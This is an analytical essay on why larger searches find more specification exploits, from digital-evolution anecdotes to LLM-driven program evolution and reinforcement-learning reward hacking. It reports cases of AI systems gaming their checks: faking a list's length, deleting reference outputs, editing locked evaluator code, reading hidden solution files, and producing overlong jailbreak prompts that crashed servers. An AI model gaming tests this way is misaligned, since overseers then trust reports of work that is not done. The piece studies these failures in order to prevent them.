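The organisers asked for anecdotes on mailing lists for digital evolution researchers. They received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes as a "greatest hits" collection. Only two of its four categories concern exploits, either of fitness functions that rewarded the wrong thing or of bugs in simulators or hardware. The other two cover valid solutions that nobody had expected and results that resemble biology.

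Lehman and colleagues conclude that surprise is common in digital evolution. This may well be true, but their collection of anecdotes can't show it, because runs with ordinary results produce no anecdotes. Ninety stories could come from a thousand runs or from ten million. Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying researchers next, which could supply the missing total number of runs.

Many exploits are also never published. Feldt (2002), in *An Interactive Software Development Workbench based on Biomimetic Algorithms*, writes that other researchers had experiences like his but that few mentioned them in their final papers. He quotes Peter Bentley, who describes developers adding a constraint each time a bug appears and never publishing the bug. So the published record omits both ordinary runs and many exploits, and we can't tell which omission is larger.

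Observed exploits are also biased toward the common ones. Suppose a fitness function has one loophole that appears in half of all runs and 100 others that each appear in one run in a thousand. A laboratory that does five runs has a 97 percent chance of seeing the common loophole and sees an average of 0.5 rare loopholes. Across many such laboratories, counting each loophole once per laboratory, about two thirds of the exploits seen would be the common one, although 99 percent of the loopholes are rare.

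The collection occasionally reports a usable frequency. In an experiment by Richard Lenski and colleagues, a complex logical function evolved in about half of the replicate populations. The researchers wanted this result, so it was not an exploit, but a similar figure for an exploit would be very useful. If every evaluation had the same chance of success, a rate of one half would mean that Bπ, the evaluation budget times the exploit probability, was 0.69. Doubling the budget would then raise the rate to 75 percent.

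### How readily the exploits appeared

For most of the exploits, the only evidence of frequency is an adverb.

| Exploit | How readily it appeared | Candidates per generation |
|---|---|---|
| Sims's falling creatures | In his first attempts to evolve walking | Several hundred |
| Feldt's aircraft brakes | "Almost immediately" | 1,000 |
| Wall-walking in the game NERO | "Consistently" | Not given |
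| Krcah's motionless towers | "Occasionally" | Not given |
| The Q\*bert scoring bug | In one of three runs | 798 |

Sims's case, in which creatures grew tall and fell over, hardly involves a rare target. A rigid pole that topples about its foot lands with its centre half its height away, so its average speed over ten seconds is proportional to its height. Any mutation that adds a little height therefore earns partial credit by raising the score a little. *Evolved Virtual Creatures* describes populations of several hundred, but a much smaller population could probably have found the same exploit. Sims closed the loophole by letting each creature settle before scoring began.

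Nick Cheney's soft robots may have followed a similar fitness gradient. His simulator calculated motion in coarser time steps when a robot had fewer cells, and evolution reduced the robots to a few cells. The steps were then so coarse that a robot's lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected the contact. The simulator then pushed the cells back out, which gave the robots free energy and sent them drifting quickly across the ground.

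Robert Feldt's exploit looks more like a single discovery. In 1997 he was evolving programs to control the cable brakes that stop aircraft on a runway. He expected the search to take many generations, but nearly perfect scores appeared almost at once. Lehman and colleagues attribute them to an overflow, in which a force too large for the computer to store became zero. In Feldt's earlier account, the programs instead returned "not a number", a special value for undefined results, at a particular point in the simulation, and the faulty simulator then treated the aircraft as safely stopped.

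Feldt fixed the fault and restarted the experiment. In *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming* (1998), he reports 80 runs, each with 1,000 programs and 200 generations, or 16 million evaluations in all. He tested the best program from each run on 10,000 combinations of aircraft mass and speed. The most reliable program failed 392 of these tests, and the average was about 1,300 failures. The exploit was far easier to find than a controller that passed every test.

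If the original run was the same size, we can roughly estimate π. An exploit with at least an even chance of appearing among 1,000 random programs has a π of at least 0.0007, or an effective order of at most 10.5. If the exploit took five generations to appear, and selection did not make it more likely, the upper limit on the order is about 12.8. Neither figure is surprising. Feldt's programs could divide, and in ordinary floating-point arithmetic zero divided by zero is "not a number". Unless the system guarded against this, a great many programs could have triggered the fault.

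Selection then spread the exploit, and Feldt recalls that every program in the population soon used it. *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases* (Feldt, 1999) reports a tournament size of five for a larger set of 400 runs, so each parent was the best of five programs. With tournaments of that size, the descendants of a single unbeatable program among 1,000 would make up about 96 percent of the population after five generations, provided that it was drawn for a tournament in the first generation and its copies stayed intact. A larger population would have made little difference to an exploit this common and this strong.

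The same is probably true of NERO, a video game in which robots evolve while people play. Players put up walls so that the robots would learn to walk around them. During development, the robots consistently evolved a wiggle that carried them straight up the walls because of a little-known bug in the game engine. If "consistently" means 95 percent of runs, ten times as many candidates could add at most five percentage points. One tenth as many would cut the rate to 26 percent if every candidate had the same chance of finding the wiggle, but the drop would be smaller if the robots could learn it in stages.

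Population size might have mattered most in Peter Krcah's case. He evolved creatures to jump and scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Most runs seem to have produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres. Occasionally a run produced a tall tower that never moved. If one run in ten did so, and each candidate had an equal chance of starting a tower, ten times as many candidates per run would raise the share of runs producing towers to 65 percent.

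But an exploit can appear in few runs without having a low π. As with Sims, extra height would have raised the score gradually, and towers may have been rare only because jumpers usually reached higher scores first. In that case, a larger population could have made towers more or less common, depending on which kind of creature scored better early. To tell these explanations apart, Krcah would have needed to count towers in the early generations as well as at the end.

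He tried to close the loophole by measuring how far the block that started lowest rose above the ground. Some creatures with a heavy head on a long thin pole then improved their scores nearly tenfold by falling head first, which swung the foot of the pole into the air. The new fitness function had its own easy exploit, so a π measured under the old one would not have helped predict it.

### A surprising solution that filled more of the space

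Surprising exploits can be common, as an experiment by Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici shows. They built small robots with two wheels and two light sensors, and evolved the strengths of the connections between sensors and wheels so that the robots would reach a light. In the textbook solution, each sensor drives the wheel on the opposite side, so the robot keeps correcting its heading as it drives forward. Evolution often produced robots that spun toward the light in loops, and some that backed into it.

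Watson and Ficici found that spinning worked over an extremely large part of the search space, while the textbook solution needed a delicate balance of connection strengths and occupied a tiny part. Spinning was a valid solution, not an exploit. It still worked when the motors ran fast, coped better with differences between individual robots, and was less likely to leave a robot stuck in a corner.

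Lehman and colleagues don't report what share of random settings produces each behaviour, but a hypothetical example shows why the shares matter. Suppose 10 percent of random settings produce a spinner and 0.1 percent produce the textbook robot. A random population of 100 almost certainly contains a spinner but has only about a 10 percent chance of containing a textbook robot. With 3,000 candidates, that chance rises to 95 percent. The smaller population usually has no textbook robot to compete with the spinners, whereas the larger one usually contains both, so the higher-scoring behaviour can be selected.

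The same reasoning applies if an exploit replaces either robot. When the exploit is common, a larger population makes the search more likely to find a rarer, higher-scoring intended solution. A larger population also makes the search more likely to find an exploit that is rare and scores highest. Stories about surprising results don't show which case is more common, because researchers base their expectations on textbook designs, not on how much of the search space each behaviour occupies.

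### The scoring bug in Q\*bert

The best-documented rare exploit in the collection comes from the Atari game Q\*bert, in which the player hops around a pyramid of platforms and has to change the colour of all of them. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained neural networks to play it and seven other Atari games. They used a simple evolution strategy from the 1970s. Each generation had 798 noisy copies of a network with about 1.7 million weights. Each copy played one game, and only the 50 best affected the next network. The hardware determined the number of copies, since 399 processors scored two each and one more tested the current network.

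Evolution found two ways to exploit the game. One network lured an enemy into following it off the edge. It lost a life each time, but killing the enemy earned enough points to win the life back, so it could keep repeating the trick. Another network finished the first level and then hopped about apparently at random. For reasons that Chrabaszcz and colleagues couldn't explain, the game didn't move on to the second level. Instead, the platforms blinked and the score climbed to nearly a million. According to Lehman and colleagues, the previous record was around 24,000, and even the game's original developers, who had written a different version, hadn't known of the bug.

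Chrabaszcz and colleagues made three training runs for each game in their main comparison, and replayed the final network from each run 30 times. After a fifth of the training time or less, the three Q\*bert networks averaged 8,000, 6,625 and 5,850 points. At the end of training, they averaged 263,242, 16,673 and 5,137. The first average is so high because of the bug. Most of that network's games were unremarkable, but it triggered the bug in 8 of its 30 replays and scored nearly a million points each time.

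The bug turned up in one of three runs, which is too few to give a useful estimate of its frequency. The 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate is 0.8 to 91 percent. Even if every game had the same chance of revealing the bug and we knew exactly how many games each run played, the possible values of π would span a factor of about 280, or eight bits of effective order. The sample is also selected, since Q\*bert would probably not be in the collection if none of the three runs had found the bug. Chrabaszcz and colleagues did three more runs with each of five other numbers of parents, but they don't report how many of those runs found it.

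π can't have been constant in any case. The network had to finish the first level, in a particular way, before the bug could appear, and a network with random weights would hardly ever do that. The ordinary score rewarded much of the skill that the exploit needed, so its π among random networks could be minute while its π among trained ones was quite high. The three runs do show that 798 copies per generation and ten hours on 400 processors were enough at least once. They provide no evidence about the effect of population size, because every run used the same one.

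The evolution strategy also found the bug despite its averaging, which tends to hide narrow peaks. Chrabaszcz and colleagues weight the 50 best copies by rank, with about 8 percent of the total weight on the top copy and about half on the top ten. A single lucky copy could therefore shift the network only slightly, so it seems likely that several copies found the bug in the same generation or that the network was already close to finding it. In either case, the exploit was probably not confined to a very small region of the network's weight space.

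The exploit was also fragile when the weights stayed fixed. It failed in 22 of the replays, which changed only the start of each game, by up to 30 idle moves. The algorithm scored each copy on one game, so a copy as capable as the final network would have shown the exploit only about 27 percent of the time. The search would then need nearly four times as many such copies to see one success.

An inspector who watched five games by the final network would also miss the bug 21 percent of the time, and one who watched ten would miss it 4.5 percent of the time. Charles Ofria had a similar problem with digital organisms. He tested each mutant separately and removed those that copied themselves faster than their parents. Some organisms evolved to randomize whether they performed the tasks that sped up their copying, and one that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing his test.

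### When one candidate changes the others' scores

All the calculations so far assume that one candidate's behaviour has no effect on another's score. This assumption failed in one series of experiments with GenProg, the program-repair system, which scored each candidate program by comparing its output with the correct output stored in text files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly had perfect scores although they were plainly still broken. One of them had deleted the files, and with no correct output to compare against, the test gave perfect scores to that program and all the other candidates.

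Weimer (2013), in *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*, summarises the evolved "fix" as deleting the trusted output and printing nothing. Lehman and colleagues trace the story to work by Schulte, Forrest and Weimer (2010), in *Automated Program Repair through the Evolution of Assembly Code*, who used populations of 40 and at most ten generations. They ran candidates in a virtual machine to protect the host computer, and dropped two test programs because they could not isolate their badly behaved variants well enough. But the 2010 paper doesn't mention the deletion, and it describes the scoring of each variant as independent.

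Deleting the files changes the role of population size. Suppose a search scores candidates one after another and each has probability π of deleting the files. The candidate in position j gets a false perfect score if it or any earlier candidate deletes them, which has probability 1 − (1 − π)^j. Adding this up over a generation of n gives

n − (1 − π)(1 − (1 − π)^n)/π,

which is close to πn²/2 when nπ is small. The number of false perfect scores therefore grows with the square of the population size, not in proportion to it.

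The table applies this to 400 evaluations, the limit for a run by Schulte and colleagues, with π set at one in a thousand for illustration. The calculation assumes that selection does not change π between generations.

| How the files are protected | False perfect scores, ten generations of 40 | False perfect scores, one generation of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Each candidate gets its own copy | 0.4 | 0.4 |
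| Someone restores the files after each generation | 8.1 | 70.5 |
| Nobody restores the files | 70.5 | 70.5 |

The chance that some candidate deletes its files is 33 percent in every cell, as the supply formula predicts, but the number of other candidates that benefit varies. If someone restores the files after each generation, a large population is worse than a small one with the same evaluation budget, because more candidates benefit from each deletion. If nobody restores them, only the total number of evaluations matters.

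Selection plays almost no part in this. In the gambler's ruin model, a new exploit has to win contests and leave copies before it can take over, but the program that deletes the files needs to run only once. Even if it crashes immediately afterwards or leaves no offspring, the other candidates keep their perfect scores until someone restores the files. Once every score is the same, selection can't favor good repairs over bad ones, and the population begins to lose any progress towards a real repair through drift. Giving each candidate its own copy of the files makes the scores independent again, and a program that deletes its own copy then has to spread like any other exploit.

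Candidates can also interfere with the search without raising any candidate's score. Weimer lists GenProg candidates that killed the shell that launched them, and others that used so much memory that the operating system shut down processes at random, including GenProg itself. Some emailed the developers so often that Amazon, whose computers were running them, suspected spam. A run with more candidates is more likely to contain one of these programs, which may end the run before it finds a repair or an exploit.

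Other GenProg exploits needed no interference and were probably common. GenProg was given five tests of a web server's ordinary functions and one that exposed a security hole. It closed the hole by removing the server's ability to accept POST requests, which browsers use to submit data. None of the five tests covered POST requests, and adding one that did led to a high-quality repair. Deleting code is one of GenProg's basic mutations, so an exploit that removes a feature may be only a step or two from the original program. Weimer suggests checking whether an empty program, an endless loop or a program that always crashes would pass each test. Random changes to code easily produce all three, and a designer can check for them before the search begins, whatever the population size.

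## What changes when a language model proposes the candidates?

GenProg's random edits could easily delete a feature or empty a program, but they had almost no chance of writing a new function that passes a test without behaving correctly. A language model can write one in a single step. Switching to a language model can therefore change the exploit probability, π, by a far larger factor than any realistic change in population size changes the number of candidates.

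### Evolution by prompt

*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes the usual cycle. The system picks a parent program from a database, favouring high scorers. It puts the parent's code, a description of the problem and a request for improvements into a prompt, and a language model returns a change to the code. An automatic evaluator runs and scores the new program, and the system adds it to the database. The cycle repeats hundreds or thousands of times. Many systems divide the database into islands that evolve separately and occasionally exchange their best programs, so that one early success doesn't take over the search.

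The best-known system is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. Its users supply a problem statement, a starting program and an evaluation function that the search can't modify (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*). A run can last several days and produce tens of thousands of programs. In *Let the Barbarians In*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared three open-source systems on computer-systems problems using only 100 iterations per run.

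*Frontis-MA1* (2026), which presents a model trained for this kind of search, treats the proposer as a probability distribution over programs that depends on the task, the type of request (draft, improve, debug or combine) and the parent programs in the prompt. π is the total probability of the programs that contain the exploit, so it can change whenever the prompt does. Training makes programs that scored well more probable, so if the evaluator misses an exploit during training, π may rise before the search begins.

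### A trick that random typing would never find

Suppose a score depends on the length of a list that the program returns. In Python, 48 characters can define a new kind of list whose reported length is always 999. Random typing, with 96 characters to choose from, would produce that exact text about once in 10^95 attempts, which corresponds to an effective order of 316. Equivalent wordings would improve the odds, but not enough for any real population to find one.

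For a language model, the same trick is ordinary code. Python lets programmers redefine how an object's length is calculated, and tutorials explain how. If a model proposed the trick once in 500 candidates, the trick's effective order would be 9, and there would be a 95 percent chance that it appeared at least once in about 1,500 independent candidates.

Models propose things they have probably seen in training. In one of Cheng and colleagues' tests, a search that started from a program scheduling database transactions at random reached the best published method within 100 iterations. They think the paper describing that method was probably in the model's training data. But an exploit that needs a long, meaningless-looking input may remain very rare, because people seldom write such text.

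### What AlphaEvolve's users encountered

Bäuerle and colleagues studied 11 mathematicians, all faculty members or senior researchers at universities in the United States and Europe. For three months, the mathematicians used AlphaEvolve on problems they chose and created more than 2,300 experiments. The study drew on interviews, messages in a shared discussion channel and system logs.

One participant reported that AlphaEvolve had created a new type of list and "updated the meaning of length", an exploit much like the example above. Participants found such exploits hard to foresee and laborious to rule out. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes another exploit, from early AlphaEvolve runs meant to find prompts that get past a model's safeguards. The evaluator counted a missing response as a success, so some runs produced prompts so long that they crashed the server.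 Weimer suggested checking whether a program that always crashes would pass the test, and that check applies here too.

The mathematicians could test a setup with few resources before starting a full run. At this stage, a second language-model agent, the critique agent, looked for flaws in the evaluation function. Its prompt listed patterns that had led to exploits while the AlphaEvolve team was developing the system. Bäuerle and colleagues found the agent effective against common exploits, but others still emerged regularly during the runs. They don't report how many exploits occurred with or without the agent, so we can't estimate π, or how much the agent reduced it, from the study.

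Past cases are biased toward common loopholes, so a reviewer that works from them will be too. In the earlier example of one loophole of effective order ten and 1,024 of order twenty, closing the common, order-ten loophole nearly halves the expected number of different loopholes found in 100 candidates, from 0.19 to 0.10. In 10,000 candidates, it lowers the number only from 10.7 to 9.7. The mathematicians also made short exploratory runs before long ones, and these are biased toward common loopholes too.

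### What the model may change, and what it learned from

Cheng and colleagues found that exploits were more frequent and subtler when the model could rewrite a whole file than when it could edit only a marked section. In a task about placing language models on graphics processors, a full rewrite deleted the variable that set the memory limit. The new program caught the resulting error and continued without a limit. If the variable had been outside the editable section, π for this exploit would have been zero, so no population could have found it.

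That protection works only if the system enforces it. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a search for programs that decide which parts of a language model's working memory to keep. Some programs scored well by keeping everything, because the evaluator didn't check the size limit. At iteration 1,264 of one run, a program also scored well by keeping everything, this time by changing code the designers had meant to lock. The default prompt didn't mention the markers around the editable section.

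If every candidate in that run had the same chance π of making this change, and this candidate was the first to make it, the 95 percent confidence interval for π runs from about 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 340. A run of 100 iterations would then find the exploit between 0.2 and 25 percent of the time.

π also depends on the model. Ishibashi and colleagues gave coding agents the problem of packing 26 circles into a square, and the more capable models exploited the evaluator at higher rates. A case from the video game Minecraft suggests that training data matters too. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) recount it in *AI Finds A Way*, a sequel to the collection by Lehman and colleagues. OpenAI researchers trained agents to imitate videos of people playing, then improved them by reinforcement learning. Because of a glitch, an item could appear in the inventory without the player making it, and the reward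 counted it anyway. An agent trained on a broad range of videos learned to use the glitch. Another, trained only on the first few minutes of human games, did not. The researchers' hypothesis is that the second agent was better at making tools properly, which led to larger rewards later. If so, the exploit lost partly because the intended route was easier to find.

### A planted loophole as a measurement of π

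These cases show that π varies, but few give a rate. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) measured rates directly by planting loopholes in text-based games and automatically recording whether a model used them.

In one experiment, five models played Wordle, guessing a secret five-letter word. They could also browse a simulated file system containing a file with the answer. The experiment had six difficulty levels, numbered 0 to 5, for finding the file. At level 0, the prompt gave its location. At higher levels, it lay among decoys or in deeper folders, and at level 5 it was also encrypted, with the key stored elsewhere. Each model made 30 attempts, or trajectories, at each level.

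The exploit rate fell steadily as the file became harder to find. Two models, qwen3.6-plus and kimi-k2.5, read the file in every attempt at level 0 and in none at any higher level. With 95 percent confidence, their π was above 90 percent at level 0 and averaged less than 2 percent over the other five levels. The models, game and payoff stayed the same, so the difference must come from the file's location or the prompt. The prompt could be the cause, because a model told where a file is may treat reading it as permitted.

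Roth and colleagues also ran a broader benchmark with 12 models and 21 games. The table gives the exploit rates of four models for three kinds of loophole.

| Model | Reading a hidden solution | Using a bug in the game | Reading the opponent's instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| grok-4.1-fast | 56.3% | 32% | 25.7% |
| gpt-5-codex | 23.6% | 40% | 26.5% |
| gemini-3.1-pro | 7.2% | 8% | 34.3% |
| gpt-5.4 | 0% | 28% | 2.9% |

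The hidden-solution column covers 11 games with five attempts each. A model with no exploits in 55 attempts could still have a π of up to 5 percent, so π differs by a factor of at least ten between the models at the top and bottom of that column. The ranking of the models is not the same for all three loopholes, so a π measured for one loophole is a poor guide to π for another. In other experiments, exploit rates generally rose when the games were harder and fell when the prompt forbade hacking, though not to zero.

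These rates describe single attempts, without selection between them. They also count every reading of the file as an exploit, even if the model opened it out of something like curiosity, which Roth and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

### Samples that resemble one another

In another experiment, each model played ten games of Wordle in a row and kept a record of the earlier ones. Once a model had used the hidden solution, it almost always did so again. Attempts that share a context are therefore not independent, although the supply formula assumes they are.

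Samples from the same model and prompt can resemble one another even without a shared history. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) analysed 12,000 responses to requests for new uses for plastic bottles. Differences between samples from the same model and prompt made up only 11 to 34 percent of the total variance.

Survey statisticians have a standard correction for correlated answers, which *Batch-of-Thought* (2026) applies to language models. If ρ is the average correlation between two samples, n samples are worth about

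n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. When ρ is 0.1, 100 samples are worth 9.2 and 1,000 are worth 9.9. The number can never exceed 1/ρ, here 10.

Measured correlations can be much higher. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) asked models to rate the same items ten times and found ρ between 0.50 and 0.93, which made ten ratings worth only 1.1 to 1.8 independent ones. Using different models doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), answers from five models had a correlation of about 0.52, so the five answers were worth about 1.6 independent ones.

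The correction was designed for the precision of an average, so it is only a rough guide to the chance of finding at least one rare exploit. Suppose π averages 0.01 over many possible prompts, ρ is 0.1, and a search draws 100 candidates from one of those prompts. Independent candidates would include an exploit 63 percent of the time. Replacing 100 with 9.2 lowers this to 9 percent. The true figure depends on how the exploits are spread across prompts, and very different patterns can have the same π and ρ:

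- If 9 percent of prompts produce the exploit in 11 percent of candidates, and the rest never produce it, the chance is 9 percent.
- If one prompt in 1,000 produces it in every candidate, and the rest produce it in 0.9 percent, the chance is 60 percent.

The values of ρ above also come from judgments with common answers. Estimating ρ for an exploit would require seeing it many times, which is seldom possible if the exploit is rare.

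Correlation doesn't change the expected number of exploits, which is one per 100 candidates in both examples. In the first example, most batches contain no exploits, but those that do contain 11 on average. The extra copies help an exploit that selection could easily lose. By the corrected gambler's ruin formula, an exploit that wins 51 percent of its contests takes over a population of 100 in 3.9 percent of runs if the candidates are independent, and in 3.3 percent if they cluster as in the first example. For an exploit that always wins, the figures are 63 and 9 percent. Correlation therefore protects most against exploits with a large advantage.

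An evolutionary search changes its prompt as it chooses new parents, so its candidates should vary more than repeated samples from one prompt. This benefit shrinks if the database fills with versions of the same program.

### Sizing formulas for twenty candidates

Some systems use populations far smaller than any in Cantú-Paz's tests. In *Co-evolving Agent Architectures and Interpretable Reasoning for Automated Optimization*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) evolved step-by-step procedures that a language model follows to solve planning and scheduling problems. They varied the population size from 6 to 20 and ran each search for eight generations. Average accuracy on test problems was 81.2 percent with 6 candidates, 86.8 percent with 10 and 87.4 percent with 20. Going from 10 to 20 nearly doubled the number of tokens used.

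With random bits, a starting population of 20 has at least a 95 percent chance of containing a given pattern only if π is at least 14 percent, and patterns of three or more bits fall below that threshold. The search can work with so few candidates because the language model often proposes useful procedures.

Huang and colleagues measured accuracy, not exploits, but we can use the supply formula to predict exploits. The three population sizes allow at most 54, 90 and 180 candidates, counting the starting population and eight further generations. The table assumes that candidates are independent and that π is constant.

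| Exploit probability (π) | Population of 6 | Population of 10 | Population of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.7% | 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 1% | 42% | 60% | 84% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 9% | 16% |
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 1.8% |

Population size matters most, in percentage points, for exploits that the model proposes about once in a hundred candidates. A run at any of these sizes finds much more common exploits and usually misses much rarer ones. If ρ were 0.1 across the whole run, the rough correction would make 54 candidates worth 8.6 independent ones and 180 worth 9.5, and the differences between population sizes would almost disappear, even in the 1 percent row.

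The gambler's ruin model fits these systems less well, because a language model can propose an exploit again after its last copy is gone. Huang and colleagues also carry the best fifth of each population forward, and the systems that Ishibashi and colleagues describe keep scored programs in a database. A high-scoring exploit is therefore hard to lose. Once it serves as a parent, its code appears in later prompts, which makes further copies more likely. Ishibashi and colleagues dealt with this by having a second agent inspect each new program and exclude suspected exploits from the pool of parents.

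The number of candidates is also a poor measure of effort when some take much more computation than others. Ishibashi and colleagues used 40 million tokens per run and got better circle packings from fewer candidates with more reasoning for each. For a fixed number of tokens, the expected number of exploits is proportional to π divided by the number of tokens per candidate. If a carefully reasoned candidate takes five times as many tokens as a quick one, switching to careful candidates produces more exploits on average only if their π is more than five times as high.

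## Do experiments that draw more samples find more exploits?

The supply formula predicts that drawing more samples from a language model will turn up more exploits. Researchers can test this by sampling a model thousands of times on the same problem. Several recent experiments varied the number of samples, but nearly all also changed something else.

### Sampling without learning

The simplest use of extra samples is best-of-n, where a model writes n candidates and a scoring program picks the one with the highest score. The model doesn't change, so π is the same for every draw. As *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes, the chance of finding a rare exploit then depends only on how often the model produces it and the number of draws. If the exploit always gets the top score, the supply formula gives the chance that best-of-n returns it.

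*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports experiments that drew up to 75 candidates from models that control robots. As expected, the more candidates there were, the more often the winner was one whose score was too high. Choosing at random among the high scorers helped only modestly.

*On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) found no such growth. A second language model chose each of an agent's actions from four or eight proposals. A judge labelled 17 of 2,300 passing attempts as reward hacking: nine with four proposals, four with eight, and four without selection. So few cases can't rule out a moderate effect in either direction. But extra samples help an exploit much less when selection doesn't use the score it exploits. The second model rated proposals by how much progress they seemed to make, not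 by the final test result, so an action that exploited the tests had no automatic advantage.

### When a group of rollouts teaches something

Reinforcement learning changes the model, so finding an exploit once can make it more likely to appear again. GRPO, which Qiu and colleagues compared with an evolution strategy, scores a group of rollouts (complete attempts at the task) for each prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from each rollout's reward and usually divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of that rollout.

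If the reward is simply pass or fail, a group in which every rollout passes has only zero advantages, and so does a group in which every rollout fails. The model learns nothing from either. When each rollout passes with probability p, a group of G rollouts gives no signal with probability

p^G + (1 − p)^G.

Liu, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *Explorer-Zero*, calculate that when each rollout has a success chance of p = 0.01, a group of 16 gives no signal about 85 percent of the time and a group of 64 about 53 percent. Reducing that to below 5 percent takes 299 rollouts, about what the supply formula 3/π gives with p in place of π. Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, calculate that for p = 0.05, raising the group size from 8 to 32 increases the chance of a useful group from 34 to 81 percent. Both calculations treat rollouts as independent, although samples from the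 same prompt often resemble one another.

These researchers wanted models to find correct solutions, but the algorithm reinforces an exploit in the same way. The effect depends on how the rest of the group does. If ten of 16 rollouts solve the problem and the other six exploit the test, all 16 pass and training favours neither approach. If 15 fail and one exploits the test, training reinforces only the exploit. Training therefore reinforces exploits most on problems that the model can seldom solve.

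Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes how quickly a rare pattern can become common. The company asked a model with about one billion parameters for stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded one particular word. It repeated the experiment with six words. "Forgotten" appeared in 7.8 percent of stories at the start and in half of them after 11 training steps. "Midnight" started at 1.6 percent and took 18 steps to reach half, and "copper" started at 0.31 percent and took 45. "Tuesday" started at 0.16 percent and had reached 48 percent when training stopped after 100 steps.

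The experiment doesn't support Prime Intellect's conclusion that no level of rarity is safe. At 128 stories per step, 100 steps produce 12,800 stories, and about 20 of them would have mentioned Tuesday even without learning. Training can't reinforce a pattern that never appears, and a pattern that appeared once in a million stories would be missing from about 99 percent of such runs.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses what can happen once exploits appear regularly. As exploits make up more of the accepted answers, they contribute more to the training signal, which favours further growth. Other effects can oppose this growth. For example, training on correct answers can make exploits less likely. The paper's equations follow the average signal and leave out sampling noise, so they don't include the number of rollouts. That number matters most before this stage,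 while the exploit is still missing from most groups.

### Earlier hacking with more rollouts

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, ran the experiment that comes closest to testing sample size with a real exploit. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on programming problems, in 325 runs with more than 19 million rollouts. The reward had one of two deliberate loopholes:

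- **Overwrite:** the prompt said that a function called `run_tests()` would check the solution, but didn't show the function. A model could write its own version that accepted anything.
- **Lazy:** the prompt showed a few example tests and asked for minimal code that passed them. A model could store the expected answers instead of solving the problem.

A solution that used the loophole received the same reward as a correct one. Deng and colleagues define the onset of hacking as the first training step in which at least half of the rollouts hack. Of the 325 runs, 305 used the overwrite loophole, including all those that varied the number of rollouts per prompt.

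They found that increasing the number of rollouts per prompt from 16 to 32 or 64 could make hacking start earlier. They explain this with the supply argument that when hacking is rare, more rollouts make it more likely that one of them hacks and that training reinforces it. Each training step used 16 prompts, so 16 rollouts per prompt gave 256 rollouts per step and 64 gave 1,024. If one rollout in 10,000 hacked at first, the first hack would appear after about 40 steps on average with 16 rollouts per prompt, and after about 10 with 64.

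The simulator that gave the paper its name provides some indirect support. It tracks the probability that each prompt leads to a correct solution, a hack or something else, draws a group of outcomes at random, and updates the probabilities. Deng and colleagues fitted it to ten runs of the smaller model, all with 16 rollouts per prompt, then used it to predict the median onset for the larger model. Its predictions were off by 19 percent for 32 rollouts and by 8 percent for 64. A simulator fitted only to runs with 16 rollouts could therefore predict onset in larger groups fairly well.

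The number of rollouts was only one influence on the onset. Models that hacked more often before training didn't necessarily reach the onset sooner. Four prompt orders that the researchers chose with the simulator's help delayed the onset by an average of 97 percent compared with four ordinary orders. Starting with easy problems led to an earlier onset, perhaps because it grouped the hard problems late in training, when few correct solutions were left to compete with the hacks. At less than half the usual learning rate, the prediction errors were exactly zero, which suggests that hacking never reached the threshold in those runs.

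The onset also varied a lot between runs with the same settings. Deng and colleagues repeatedly split ten runs of each setting in half and used one half's median onset to predict the other's. The error averaged 24 percent across all settings and 40 percent with 32 rollouts per prompt. A comparison of group sizes based on one or two runs each could easily rank them in the wrong order.

Other loopholes may be harder for the same models to learn. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* used about 750 programming problems and 26 types of exploit. Qwen models were very slow to learn to hack there unless the prompt explicitly asked them to look for hacks. The size of the effect in SimHack may therefore depend on how easy its two loopholes were to learn.

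### Counting successful groups

SimHack increased the group size and the total number of rollouts together. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, but they studied a rare, useful action instead of an exploit.

Their models played a text game about opening obstacles with tools. A key, for example, normally opens a chest four times in five. In 5 percent of games the lock has changed, and only another tool, such as a hammer, works. The player can't tell from a single failure whether the lock has changed, but after two failures switching tools is the better choice. The researchers trained small language models from scratch on nine million games they had written themselves, so they could control how often players in the training games switched at the right time.

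When switching was rare, reinforcement learning was nearly all or nothing. Of 210 runs, 138 learned to switch for none of the nine obstacles, 53 learned it for all nine, and only 19 fell in between. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues could predict a run's chances before training from the expected number of groups in which at least one rollout would switch and win. If a rollout on problem i does so with probability qᵢ, this number is

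Σ [1 − (1 − qᵢ)^G],

where the sum runs over all the groups in the run. Each term is the supply formula for one group. About 10 expected successful groups gave a run a one in ten chance of learning to switch, 35 gave it an even chance, and 80 gave it nine chances in ten. When the researchers changed the learning rate, the optimiser or the size of the model, the count still predicted success better than the number of successful rollouts did, although some changes raised the number of groups that a run needed.

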